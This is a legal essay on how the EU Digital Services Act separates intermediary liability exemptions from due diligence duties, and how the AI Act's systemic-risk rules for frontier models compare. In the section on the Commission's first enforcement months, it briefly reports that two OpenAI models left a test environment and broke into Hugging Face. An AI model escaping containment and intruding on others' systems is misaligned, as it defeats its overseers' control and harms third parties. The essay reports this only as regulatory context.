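# The Digital Services Act's split between liability exemptions and due diligence duties as a model for regulating frontier AI

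## How the Digital Services Act separates liability from due diligence

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a European Union regulation on online intermediaries, the companies that transmit, store or spread material supplied by their users. The EU adopted it in October 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024. Chapter II contains liability exemptions, also known as safe harbours, under which an intermediary that meets certain conditions is not liable for its users' illegal content. Chapter III contains due diligence duties, which govern how a company designs and runs its service. A company that breaches one of these duties can face a heavy fine, but it does not lose the exemption as a result.

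This arrangement has become a reference point for regulating artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adopted part of it by imposing systemic-risk duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, or frontier models. Some legal scholars would give AI providers both duties and a liability exemption, though their proposals mostly concern generative AI services such as chatbots rather than frontier models.

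### The liability exemptions

The exemptions are much older than the DSA. In 1996 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, wrote that the law might have to help hosting companies steer between "accusations of censorship and exposure to liability". Two years later the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), whose section 512 exempts providers from copyright liability under certain conditions. For its e-Commerce Directive of 2000, the EU borrowed three of the American categories (conduit, caching and hosting) and took the idea of covering every area of law at once from a 1997 German statute.

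In *Rising above liability* (*Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, 2024), Martin Husovec traces this descent and defends the exemptions with an analogy to printing. A printer who was strictly liable for every text would have to vet each one. Printing would become slow and expensive, and fewer people could use it to share ideas.

The DSA carries the exemptions over almost unchanged in Articles 4 to 6. A mere conduit, such as an internet access provider, only transmits information, and a caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission. Busch (2025) explains in *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* that both have a broad exemption as long as they are not involved with the information itself. A hosting service, which stores information at a user's request, is closer to the content and has a narrower exemption.

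Article 6 protects a host that does not know about the illegal content, or that learns of it and then acts expeditiously to remove it or disable access. *To Host or Not to Host* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. "Actual knowledge" means knowing that a specific item is there and what makes it illegal. "Awareness", a looser standard, means knowing of facts from which the illegality is apparent. Awareness can expose the host only to claims for damages, while actual knowledge can also lead to criminal liability. Either may come from the host's own checks or from a user's notice, if the notice is precise enough for a diligent company to recognise the problem.

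Suppose a trader lists counterfeit handbags on an online marketplace. The marketplace is not liable for a listing it knows nothing about. Once the brand owner sends it a link and an explanation, the marketplace has to act quickly or lose its protection for that listing. Even if it loses that protection, the brand owner still needs a ground for the claim in national law or other EU law, because the exemptions do not create liability.

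A host must also remain neutral towards the content. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has worked out what that means case by case. A host can charge for its service and index or recommend users' videos without losing its neutrality. In a case between L'Oréal and eBay, however, the court held that optimising the presentation of sales listings was not neutral. Van de Kerkhof describes neutrality as a spectrum between full passivity and full control, which seems a fair account of the case law.

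Article 7 lets a provider search for illegal content on its own initiative without losing the exemption for that reason alone, although it must still deal with what it finds. Article 8 prohibits any general obligation on providers to monitor what they transmit or store, or to search for illegal activity. Courts can still order a provider to act against specific content, and Husovec notes that such injunctions soon became the main driver of European litigation against intermediaries.

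### The due diligence duties

By about 2016 the exemptions looked insufficient on their own. They had encouraged investment and given victims a way to demand removal, but they left most decisions about moderation and product design to the companies. Facebook's neglect of moderation in Myanmar showed what could happen in a market that a company found unprofitable to police. Some member states then passed their own laws. A 2017 German law, for example, gave social networks 24 hours from a complaint to remove manifestly unlawful content. The prospect of diverging national regimes was a main reason the Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020.

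Chapter III scales its duties to what a service does and how many people it reaches.

| Type of service | Main duties |
|---|---|
| All intermediaries | A point of contact; clear terms and conditions; yearly reports on content moderation |
| Hosting services | A system for notices of illegal content (Article 16); reasons for removal decisions (Article 17); alerts to the authorities about serious crimes |
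| Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public | Complaint handling and out-of-court dispute settlement (Articles 20 and 21); measures against repeat offenders (Article 23); protection of minors; no manipulative design |
| Very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs) | Risk assessment, mitigation and audit (Articles 34, 35 and 37); data access for researchers; a choice of recommender system; a public archive of advertisements |

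A platform's duties accumulate from the top of the table to the bottom. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt from the moderation reports and most of the platform duties.

The rules for the largest services apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission designates under Article 33. A service qualifies once it averages at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Revenue and headcount do not matter, so Wikipedia is on the list with Facebook and Amazon. In 2023 the Commission designated twenty platforms and two search engines.

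A designated provider must then assess the systemic risks of its service every year. The Act does not define systemic risk. Instead Article 34 lists four categories, which Bertelli and Grimoldi (2026), in *Platform responsibility under the DSA and the OSA*, summarise as follows:

- the dissemination of illegal content
- effects on fundamental rights
- effects on civic discourse and elections
- effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors

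Much of this harm can come from lawful material, so the assessment covers much more than the illegal content that the exemptions concern. It also covers the product's design, including the algorithms that select what each user sees.

Article 35 requires the provider to mitigate the risks it has found with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The Act gives examples, such as changing a recommender system or labelling manipulated media, but allows other measures. A provider does not have to eliminate the risks. Husovec gives the example of online fraud, which depends partly on how careful and skilled users are, something a platform has only limited influence over.

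The Act does not expressly settle whether the Commission may use Article 35 to make a platform ban posts that are harmful but lawful. Husovec argues that the Commission may not, because only a parliament may decide which speech is illegal. Husovec compares the platform to the organiser of a street protest. The authorities can require the organiser to take safety measures, and the organiser can choose to forbid profane placards. But the police cannot arrest someone for breaking the organiser's rule or tell the organiser to adopt it.

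Under Article 37, independent auditors examine the provider's compliance at least once a year, and the provider has to follow up on their objections. The Commission receives the documents for its own assessment, and the public can later read and criticise them.

The Commission supervises the special duties of very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs), and national authorities called Digital Services Coordinators enforce the baseline duties. If a VLOP or VLOSE provider falls short, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its total worldwide annual turnover under Article 74. The Commission issued its first non-compliance decision in December 2025.

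### How the two parts stay separate

A provider can break a due diligence duty while one of its users is posting something illegal. Recital 41 describes the duties as "independent from the question of liability of providers of intermediary services" and calls for the duties and liability to be assessed separately. (A recital is one of the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law; it guides interpretation but does not bind by itself.) Bertelli and Grimoldi give the example of a host that fails to set up the notice system Article 16 requires but might still rely on Article 6 against a claim over the content itself.

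Husovec compares platforms to banks. A bank is not usually liable for its clients' illegal transactions, but a regulator can fine it for poor anti-money-laundering procedures. Before the DSA, courts in most areas of law had to either hold a provider liable for what its user had done or impose no liability at all. The DSA's separate due diligence duties let courts and authorities hold a provider responsible for breaching its own duties without making it liable for the user's conduct.

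Husovec illustrates the difference with repeat infringers, users who repeatedly break copyright law. A video site might take down every pirated film when the rights holder complains, but never close the accounts of the people who keep uploading them. Under section 512(i) of the DMCA, a provider that fails to terminate such accounts loses its exemption. It may then share liability for its users' copyright infringements, and many rights holders can sue over many films. Under the DSA, the same site breaches Article 23(1), which requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It can face a fine, an order to change its practice, or a private action over the breach, but it keeps its exemption for the films because it removed each one when it learned of it.

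Private claims could have undone this separation. Article 54, whose text appears in Prighter's *Implementation, cooperation, penalties and enforcement*, entitles users to compensation for "any damage or loss suffered due to an infringement" of a provider's obligations. If courts counted all the harm from a user's illegal post as such damage, the exemption would give providers little protection. The negotiators saw this problem, and a compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) note covered only "direct" damage and opened with the words "Without prejudice to Article 5", then the number of the hosting exemption.

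The adopted article contains neither phrase, but Husovec reads it in a similar way. On his reading, the breach of duty must have caused the damage, and the provider pays only for the part its breach caused, which is distinct from the harm done by the person who posted the content. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, adds that a claimant must show that the damage would not have occurred if the provider had complied. This is hard to prove when the breach is a missing transparency report, but easier for someone who lost income because a platform ignored an appeal against a wrongful suspension.

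The separation is not absolute. Sometimes a host that lost its exemption because it knew about the content and did nothing has also breached a closely related due diligence duty. Husovec accepts that a national court could then treat the breach as a sign that the host fell short of the care that domestic liability law requires.

### The rejected alternative

The DSA makes its liability exemptions independent of its due diligence duties, so a provider that breaches those duties can still keep its exemption. According to Husovec, the European Parliament pushed strongly for a conditional design, in which any violation of the due diligence duties in Chapter III would have made the exemption unavailable.

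Other accounts of the negotiations suggest that Parliament was less single-minded. In October 2020 it maintained that the key principles of the liability regime were still justified (Buiten, 2021, *The Digital Services Act*). A 2021 draft report by Christel Schaldemose, who led Parliament's work on the bill, did seek stricter conditions for the exemption, but Agence Europe's *Christel Schaldemose wants to go further in fight against illegal services* links that demand to digital markets and illegal goods sold online. EFF, a digital rights group that had campaigned to preserve the exemption, reports in *Fix What is Broken vs Break What Works* that members had agreed to do so by the committee vote of December 2021.

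Unlike the Digital Services Act, section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects an intermediary from liability only if it observes due diligence and follows government guidelines. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online services broad immunity for what their users post. The law professor Danielle Citron has proposed narrowing that immunity and making it depend on duties of care that agencies could spell out.

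Husovec argues, partly on practical grounds, against making the liability exemptions conditional on compliance with the due diligence duties, a position he labels "accountability, not liability". Chapter III contains dozens of obligations, many of them deliberately vague, and each one added as a condition would make it harder for any provider to keep the exemption, until the exemption hardly existed.

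He also objects that the penalty would not fit the fault. A provider without a proper complaints system has failed to give one specific kind of help. If it loses its exemption, it becomes an accessory to someone else's entire wrong and owes damages to every victim of every such wrong. Under the independent design, the provider has to correct its system once, which benefits everyone affected.

By contrast, while the DSA was still a proposal, Buiten suggested that a provider in breach of its duties should lose the exemption, which would turn the duties into a standard of liability. She argued that the Commission, by choosing fines and periodic penalty payments, had moved the responsibility of platforms out of liability law and into regulation. She also doubted that an exemption for passive, neutral hosts still suited companies whose business consists largely of selecting and moderating content.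 She explained the Commission's approach partly on constitutional grounds. Liability rules are mostly national, and the Commission was acting under a power to harmonise the internal market, so retaining an exemption that sits above national law was easier than writing a European standard of care.

Writing about the law as adopted, Van de Kerkhof accepts the scholarly consensus that the exemptions have not changed since 2000, but thinks courts should interpret the hosting exemption more narrowly and deny it to negligent or bad-faith providers. He points out that platforms profit from illegal content and have far better moderation technology than in the early 2000s, and that the political climate now favours less moderation. He also finds nothing in the European Court of Human Rights' free-expression case law that would prevent a narrower reading.

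His strongest argument concerns notices. The exemption strikes a fair balance only if victims can notify a host of illegal content, and platforms comply poorly with their duty to make this possible. Under a strict separation, a host with a bad notice system may receive fewer valid notices, know about less illegal content, and so keep its exemption more easily. A fine may later lead the host to fix the system, but a victim whose complaint was never acted on still has no claim against the host over the content.

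Husovec's practical objection has less force against this version, because van de Kerkhof does not tie the exemption to the whole of Chapter III. He relies mainly on Article 16 (notices), Article 23 (repeat offenders) and duties in laws on particular types of content. The objection about proportion still applies, because if a platform could lose its exemption for breaching Article 23, the video site in Husovec's example would be in much the same position in Europe as in the United States. Recital 41 is also a problem for his reading. It calls for a separate assessment, and a court that followed van de Kerkhof would have to explain why that leaves room for his view.

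### A limit from data protection law

The CJEU has also restricted the exemption in another way. In August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia Digital. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, and included her telephone number and photographs of her, used without her consent. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but copies had already appeared on other sites. A first court awarded her €7,000, a second ruled for Russmedia, holding that it was a mere host, and a third referred the case to the CJEU.

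According to the press release of 2 December 2025 on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the operator of an online marketplace is a "controller" of the personal data in its advertisements under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Before publication, it must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life, and check that the advertiser is the person concerned. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse the advertisement unless the person concerned has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies. It must also take measures against the copying of such advertisements. The liability exemptions in the e-Commerce Directive do not release it from these duties. As Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) observes, a company could therefore be liable even though it had complied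 with notice and takedown.

The ruling concerned the directive, but the answer would probably be the same under the DSA, which kept the directive's exemptions. Recital 10 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) leaves the protection of personal data "solely" to the EU's data protection rules.

The judgment is less easily reconciled with the ban on general monitoring. MediaLaws' *Online platforms liability and the processing of sensitive data* interprets it as requiring only targeted and proportionate safeguards. Yet it is hard to see how an operator could find the advertisements that contain sensitive data without screening all of them. Verfassungsblog reports that actors already read the judgment in very different ways. If it extends beyond classified advertisements to social media, where users constantly post sensitive facts about other people, prompt removal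 will protect a host in far fewer cases than Article 6 suggests.

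## Which due diligence duties the AI Act applies to general-purpose models

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act set out the duties for general-purpose models. The heaviest of these duties resemble the DSA's systemic-risk duties for very large online platforms and search engines. None of these articles exempts providers from liability.

### How the top tier arose in 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by use. A company selling software to screen job applicants would face strict rules, while the developer of the underlying model would only have to cooperate. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 called this approach into question, because a single model could now serve many uses.

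The Council's position of December 2022 still focused on high-risk uses. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the eventual deal, a developer could have avoided the rules by excluding such uses in its terms. Parliament's position of June 2023 would have imposed duties on all "foundation models", then a common name for general-purpose models.

Negotiators began discussing tiered rules that autumn. Shortly before a negotiating session on 25 October, Gulf News reported that they supported extra constraints on the biggest systems and wanted to spare start-ups. The article compares the plan to the DSA, but the comparison seems to be the reporter's own. The negotiators did not yet have a written draft.

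The Council's presidency then set out a written compromise in a note of 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Under this compromise, a model would enter the top tier if its training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

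The political agreement of 8 December kept only compute as an automatic trigger and lowered the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. The number of business users became one of several criteria that the Commission can weigh when it designates a model itself. As an automatic trigger, it had been the draft's closest parallel to the DSA, under which VLOPs and VLOSEs qualify by their number of users. The agreement also limited the duty to evaluate models, which the draft had applied to every general-purpose model, to the top tier, and added a mention of fundamental rights to the definition of systemic risk.

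The AI Act's tiers resemble the DSA's, but the documented link between them is limited. The presidency's note includes recitals on how the two laws fit together, so its drafters clearly had the DSA's risk framework in mind, but it does not name the DSA as the source of the tiers. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the deal as drawing on elements of the DSA and finds the same structure in both laws, with general duties for everyone and heavier ones for the top tier.

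It traces other features to other sources. A provider's right to contest its classification resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The compute threshold came from AI governance researchers, some of whom had suggested 10^26 FLOP in a July 2023 paper.

### What the articles require

Article 51 places a model in the top tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the model's size, training data and number of users.

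Under Article 52, a provider whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that, exceptionally, its model does not pose systemic risk.

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models in both tiers. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. (Open-source models outside the top tier are exempt from some of this.) Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 then adds four duties for the top tier:

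- evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assessing and mitigating systemic risks at EU level
- recording and reporting serious incidents
- protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

Unlike the DSA, the AI Act defines systemic risk (Article 3(65)). The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build with it.

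| Element | DSA, for VLOPs and VLOSEs | AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reach: 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Capability, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
| Object | A service, including its design and use | A model, before and after its release |
| Risks | Four broad categories | Risks that meet the definition in Article 3(65) |
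| Assessment and mitigation | At least yearly, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on the risks | Required, with no interval fixed in Article 55 |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit; data access for researchers | No audit duty; the Commission can evaluate the model itself |
| Codes | Codes of conduct, as a means of mitigating risk | A code of practice, as a means of demonstrating compliance |
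| Enforcement | The Commission | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Act differs most from the Digital Services Act in its outside checks. Article 55 imposes no audit duty and leaves the assessment to the provider unless the Commission intervenes. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models partly fills this gap, because its signatories commit to using independent external evaluators in many cases.

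A platform can study how people use its own service, but a model developer may know little about the products that others will build with its model. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act recognises systemic risk in the model, but that the system in which the harm occurs may escape close oversight unless it falls into a high-risk category. He also argues that "systemic risk" in the Act mostly stands in for uncertainty about what these models will do, and that the Act leaves providers to define much of what the term means.

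### One regulatory approach or two

In *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, Palumbo (2026) treats the two regimes as a single regulatory approach. Both require companies to assess and mitigate large-scale risks to society, give them discretion over the measures, and put the Commission in charge of supervision.

Palumbo thinks the differences in wording matter less than they seem to. The AI Act's definition looks closed compared with the DSA's open list, but its phrase "society as a whole" could cover almost anything. The AI Act refers to the "Union market" and the DSA only to risks "in the Union", but both laws rest on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market, so the interests they protect may be the same.

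Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, take the wording more seriously and conclude that the DSA identifies systemic risk better. They object to the market test, which fits discrimination or damage to democratic debate awkwardly. Their main complaint is the requirement that a risk be "specific" to the most advanced capabilities. They consider three readings:

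- The type of risk must occur only in the most advanced models. This would exclude many risks, since older models can also assist cyberattacks or produce disinformation.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would count if a new model gave attackers much more of it than an older one.
- The risk must come from a capability that advanced models have, even if others share it. Large-scale discrimination and false output could then count too.

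Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule but conclude that the second reading prevails, because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to compute and benchmarks. On that reading, a severe risk falls outside the definition if it is about equally severe in old and new models.

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it to 200 laboratories. The AI Act presumes that the model belongs in the top tier, while a threshold based on the number of users, like the DSA's, would exclude it. Palumbo notes that under the AI Act a provider with few customers can still generate systemic risk. If the main danger is that one customer uses the model to attack a power grid, the AI Act's compute threshold is a better trigger than the number of users.

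Now suppose an older image generator, trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, runs inside apps with tens of millions of users, some of whom make fake nude pictures of real people. The Commission can take the number of users into account, but it must still find capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider can also reply that the risk is not specific to such models. The DSA, by contrast, covers the harm wherever the generator forms part of a VLOP, however old the technology is. (Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate such pictures without reasonable safeguards, but that prohibition is separate from the systemic-risk duties.)

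Hacker and colleagues add that a model could drop out of the top tier simply because newer models overtake it. The fixed compute threshold makes this less likely than they suggest, since a model above 10^25 FLOP stays above it. Its provider could still contest the classification, and the Commission can change the threshold.

Palumbo's account therefore fits the AI Act's method of regulation, but fits its coverage much less well. Hacker and colleagues argue more convincingly about which harms should count as systemic. They also accept that lawmakers may limit the duties to certain models for practical reasons, as long as the law does not imply that other models pose no systemic risk. On that view, the EU could keep using capability to decide which models the duties apply to and still adopt a broader idea of risk.

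### The Code of Practice and fundamental rights

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns Article 55 into more detailed commitments. Its Appendix 1.4 specifies four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model helping someone to make a weapon
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model
- cyber offence, meaning help with attacks on computer systems
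- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

During the drafting, some participants wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers, while others wanted to give equal attention to harms already occurring, such as discrimination. Hacker and colleagues call the result a compromise but see a "fundamental rights gap" in it. Appendix 1.1 includes risks to fundamental rights among the types to consider, but the list of four covers them only to a limited extent, under manipulation. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to look for other systemic risks across all the types in Appendix 1.1, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this indirect route will lead providers to examine discrimination or false output in practice.

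Much of this gap comes from the Act itself. If, as they conclude, a risk is systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models, then ordinary discrimination often does not qualify, whatever the Code says. Adding fundamental rights to Appendix 1.4 would make providers examine discrimination more closely, but a provider could still answer that an older model discriminates just as much.

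Signatories who follow the Code do not gain a presumption of conformity, although Hacker and colleagues write that they do. The November 2023 draft would have granted one, but the final Act reserves it for harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that European bodies adopt. Recital 41 of a July 2026 amendment, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, confirms that the codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A provider can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission does not have to presume that the provider complies.

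### Models inside very large platforms

When a VLOP or VLOSE builds a general-purpose model into its service, both laws can apply. Recital 118 of the AI Act subjects such models to the DSA's risk framework and presumes the corresponding AI Act duties fulfilled, unless "significant systemic risks" emerge that the DSA does not cover. This wording is almost unchanged from the November 2023 note.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that the recital seems to assume that the platform developed the model itself. If a search engine licenses another company's model, the search engine carries out the DSA assessment, and it is unclear why that should satisfy the developer's duties. The exception may matter more than the rule for frontier models, because a social network's assessment of illegal content and election risks would not normally show whether its model can help design a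 pathogen.

Hacker and colleagues fear the opposite problem, that each assessment will miss risks arising from the combination of model and platform. Their example is Grok, the chatbot whose sexual images of real people spread on X, and which the Commission is now investigating. They propose assessing how the model and the platform affect each other's risks. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues warn that platforms may have to assess risks under both laws at once, despite the recital.

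In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Hacker and colleagues had read the Commission's proposal as leaving advance investigation of such combined services entirely to its DSA team. The adopted Recital 32 is more balanced. It makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit the "first point of entry" for AI systems that form part of a VLOP or VLOSE, or that qualify as one, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Each side may use information gathered under the other law only if the company agrees, which could slow any joint assessment.

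The change concerns AI systems, the finished products, and leaves the duties for models in place. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the amended Article 75 gives the Commission exclusive power over AI systems in these large services and over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the Omnibus did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models. The Omnibus also did not turn Recital 118's presumption into a binding article.

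### What the DSA's enforcement record shows

The DSA's risk duties, in Articles 34 and 35, have applied to the first designated services since August 2023, so they offer some evidence of how Article 55 might work. The best-known decision is the Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025, over its paid blue checkmark's misleading design, its advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers' access to public data. That decision is weak evidence because none of its findings rested on the risk duties.

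By the end of that year, the risk duties themselves had led to commitments and preliminary findings but no fine. The clearest result concerned TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok's failure to assess the risks of the rewards, including addiction, before launching them. Less than four months later, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU. In 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that the marketplaces AliExpress and Temu had not properly assessed or mitigated the risk of illegal products.

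TikTok Lite is the most useful of these cases for AI because it shows that a duty to assess risks before launch can change a product without a final ruling on harm. But the Commission could see at once that an assessment was missing. Most disputes under Article 55 will probably be about whether an existing assessment is good enough, which takes more judgement to decide. For example, a claim that a model cannot help with a cyberattack is harder to check than an archive of advertisements.

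### The Commission's first months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Commission can now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

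The powers took effect shortly after OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

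On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish post on the blog TIC's en la Web, reports more than thirty recipients.

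In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). None of these accounts reports that a fine or recall has been imposed. In October the Commission published draft rules on access to evidence and time limits for fines, but these cover its new powers over AI systems, not proceedings under Article 55.

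## Whether AI providers have a liability exemption, and what liability they face

The AI Act has no liability exemption of its own, and its Article 2(5) leaves the DSA's rules on intermediary liability unchanged, as Recital 11 also states. An AI company is therefore exempt only if it meets the ordinary conditions in DSA Articles 4 to 6.

### Whose information it is

The exemptions for conduit, caching and hosting all depend on who supplied the information. The Czech Telecommunication Office's *Categories of intermediary services* describes all three services as handling information "provided by the recipient of the service", meaning the user. Under Recital 18, in the final text from the Council of the EU, the exemptions do not cover information the provider supplies itself. A chatbot handles information from both the user and the provider, so a court would have to look at each piece separately.

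| Information | Who supplies it | Is the AI or hosting company exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt or uploaded file | The user | Probably, as a host |
| A generated answer | Mainly the company's model | Probably not |
| A web page linked or quoted in an answer | The website | Unsettled |
| A chat shared by public link | The user (prompt) and the model (answer) | Probably for the prompt, doubtful for the answer |
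| A model uploaded to a hosting site | The uploader | Yes, the site is a host |

A site that stores uploaded models is the easiest case. Recital 29 of the DSA gives file storage and sharing as examples of hosting, so a site like Hugging Face is a host when it stores a model's files for the developer who uploads them. Its position is much less certain if it also runs the model for visitors, because it is then returning generated answers.

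Prompts are fairly easy to classify too. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT hosts them, because users expect to return to old conversations and so implicitly ask OpenAI to store their prompts. If someone pastes a libellous letter into a chat, OpenAI would be exempt from liability for storing it until it knew the letter was libellous. This protection matters little in practice, since hardly anyone else will see the letter.

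The generated answer matters most in deciding whether AI providers have a liability exemption. In 2023 Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued that although users request information from a model, "they can hardly be said to provide this information", because the model writes the text. They also relied on the eBay ruling on neutrality, arguing that a provider is far more involved when it generates content than when it promotes a user's listing. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that providers qualify as hosts of users' prompts, but they concede the point about outputs.

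*Beyond Intermediaries* (Bassini and Palumbo, Verfassungsblog, 2026) favours extending the exemption to AI-generated answers as part of a wider bargain. It notes that intermediaries received special treatment because they had no editorial control over what they carried. Similarly, nobody at an AI company writes or approves individual answers, and no answer appears until a user asks for one. The paper acknowledges, however, that whether these answers count as third-party content is disputable.

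The wording of Recital 18 counts against them. It excludes information that comes from the provider itself from the liability exemptions, "including where" the provider had editorial responsibility for it. Editorial responsibility is thus one example of when the exclusion applies, and text from the provider does not count as the user's just because the provider had no editorial responsibility for it.

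The argument for the exemption is strongest when the user supplied almost all of the harmful content, as when someone asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a defamatory post. If someone instead asks who a local politician is and the model invents a criminal conviction, the harmful content comes entirely from the model. A court could distinguish between these cases, but the DSA provides no test for the many requests that fall in between.

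The hosting exemption also works badly in practice for generated text, because it relies on notice and removal. ChatGPT generates each answer anew, so deleting a false accusation from one conversation does not stop the model from repeating it to the next user.

The exemptions may not cover AI answers drawn from web results. Recital 28 of the Digital Services Act mentions search engines among the services that can be exempt, but only "to the extent that" they qualify as conduit, caching or hosting services. Lorente and Gardhouse note that the Council wanted to give search engines the caching exemption outright, but the final text omits this. A conduit or cache must not modify the information it passes on. A link or an exact quotation might meet that condition, but a summary of several websites would not. Recital 119 of the AI Act describes AI search as generating "a single output that combines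 different sources of information".

A user can also publish a ChatGPT conversation through a link that anyone can open. If the user copied ChatGPT's answer into a Reddit post, Reddit would be exempt from liability as a host. OpenAI could claim the same exemption for the shared link, but the claim would probably fail because OpenAI, unlike Reddit, produced the text.

Public sharing matters more for a host's duties than for its liability exemption, which also covers private storage. A host becomes an online platform, with additional duties, when it makes information available at a user's request to "a potentially unlimited number of third parties" (definition reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*). Lorente and Gardhouse think ChatGPT's shared links don't meet this definition because ChatGPT has no public directory of them. They think custom GPTs do meet it. These are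 chatbots that paying users set up with their own instructions and files and can list publicly inside ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE), making it the first generative AI service in the DSA's top tier. OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, a deadline the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives as "by January 2027". The Commission based the designation on the search function's monthly EU users, who numbered about 159.1 million, three and a half times the threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page now reports 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September.

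ChatGPT had enough users for almost a year before it was designated a very large online search engine. The delay came from the legal question of whether a chatbot is a search engine. The DSA's definition of a search engine, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, requires "an intermediary service" that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format".

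The words "in any format" help the Commission. *Searching for Answers* (Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, Verfassungsblog, 2026) used them to argue that a service which retrieves and synthesises web pages is a search engine even if it returns no list of links. Lorente and Gardhouse would also include ChatGPT when it answers from its training alone, since the user's need for information is the same. That stretches the definition a long way, because a model answering this way does not search websites, and the DSA's rule for counting a search engine's users refers to information that the service has "indexed".

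It is harder to show that ChatGPT is an "intermediary service". Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, found the idea of designating ChatGPT surprising because it did not seem to be a conduit, caching or hosting service. Schaal and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is a host because it stores users' feedback. Lorente and Gardhouse make a similar argument about stored queries. Both arguments work in theory, but they base the classification of a search engine on storage that is incidental to searching.

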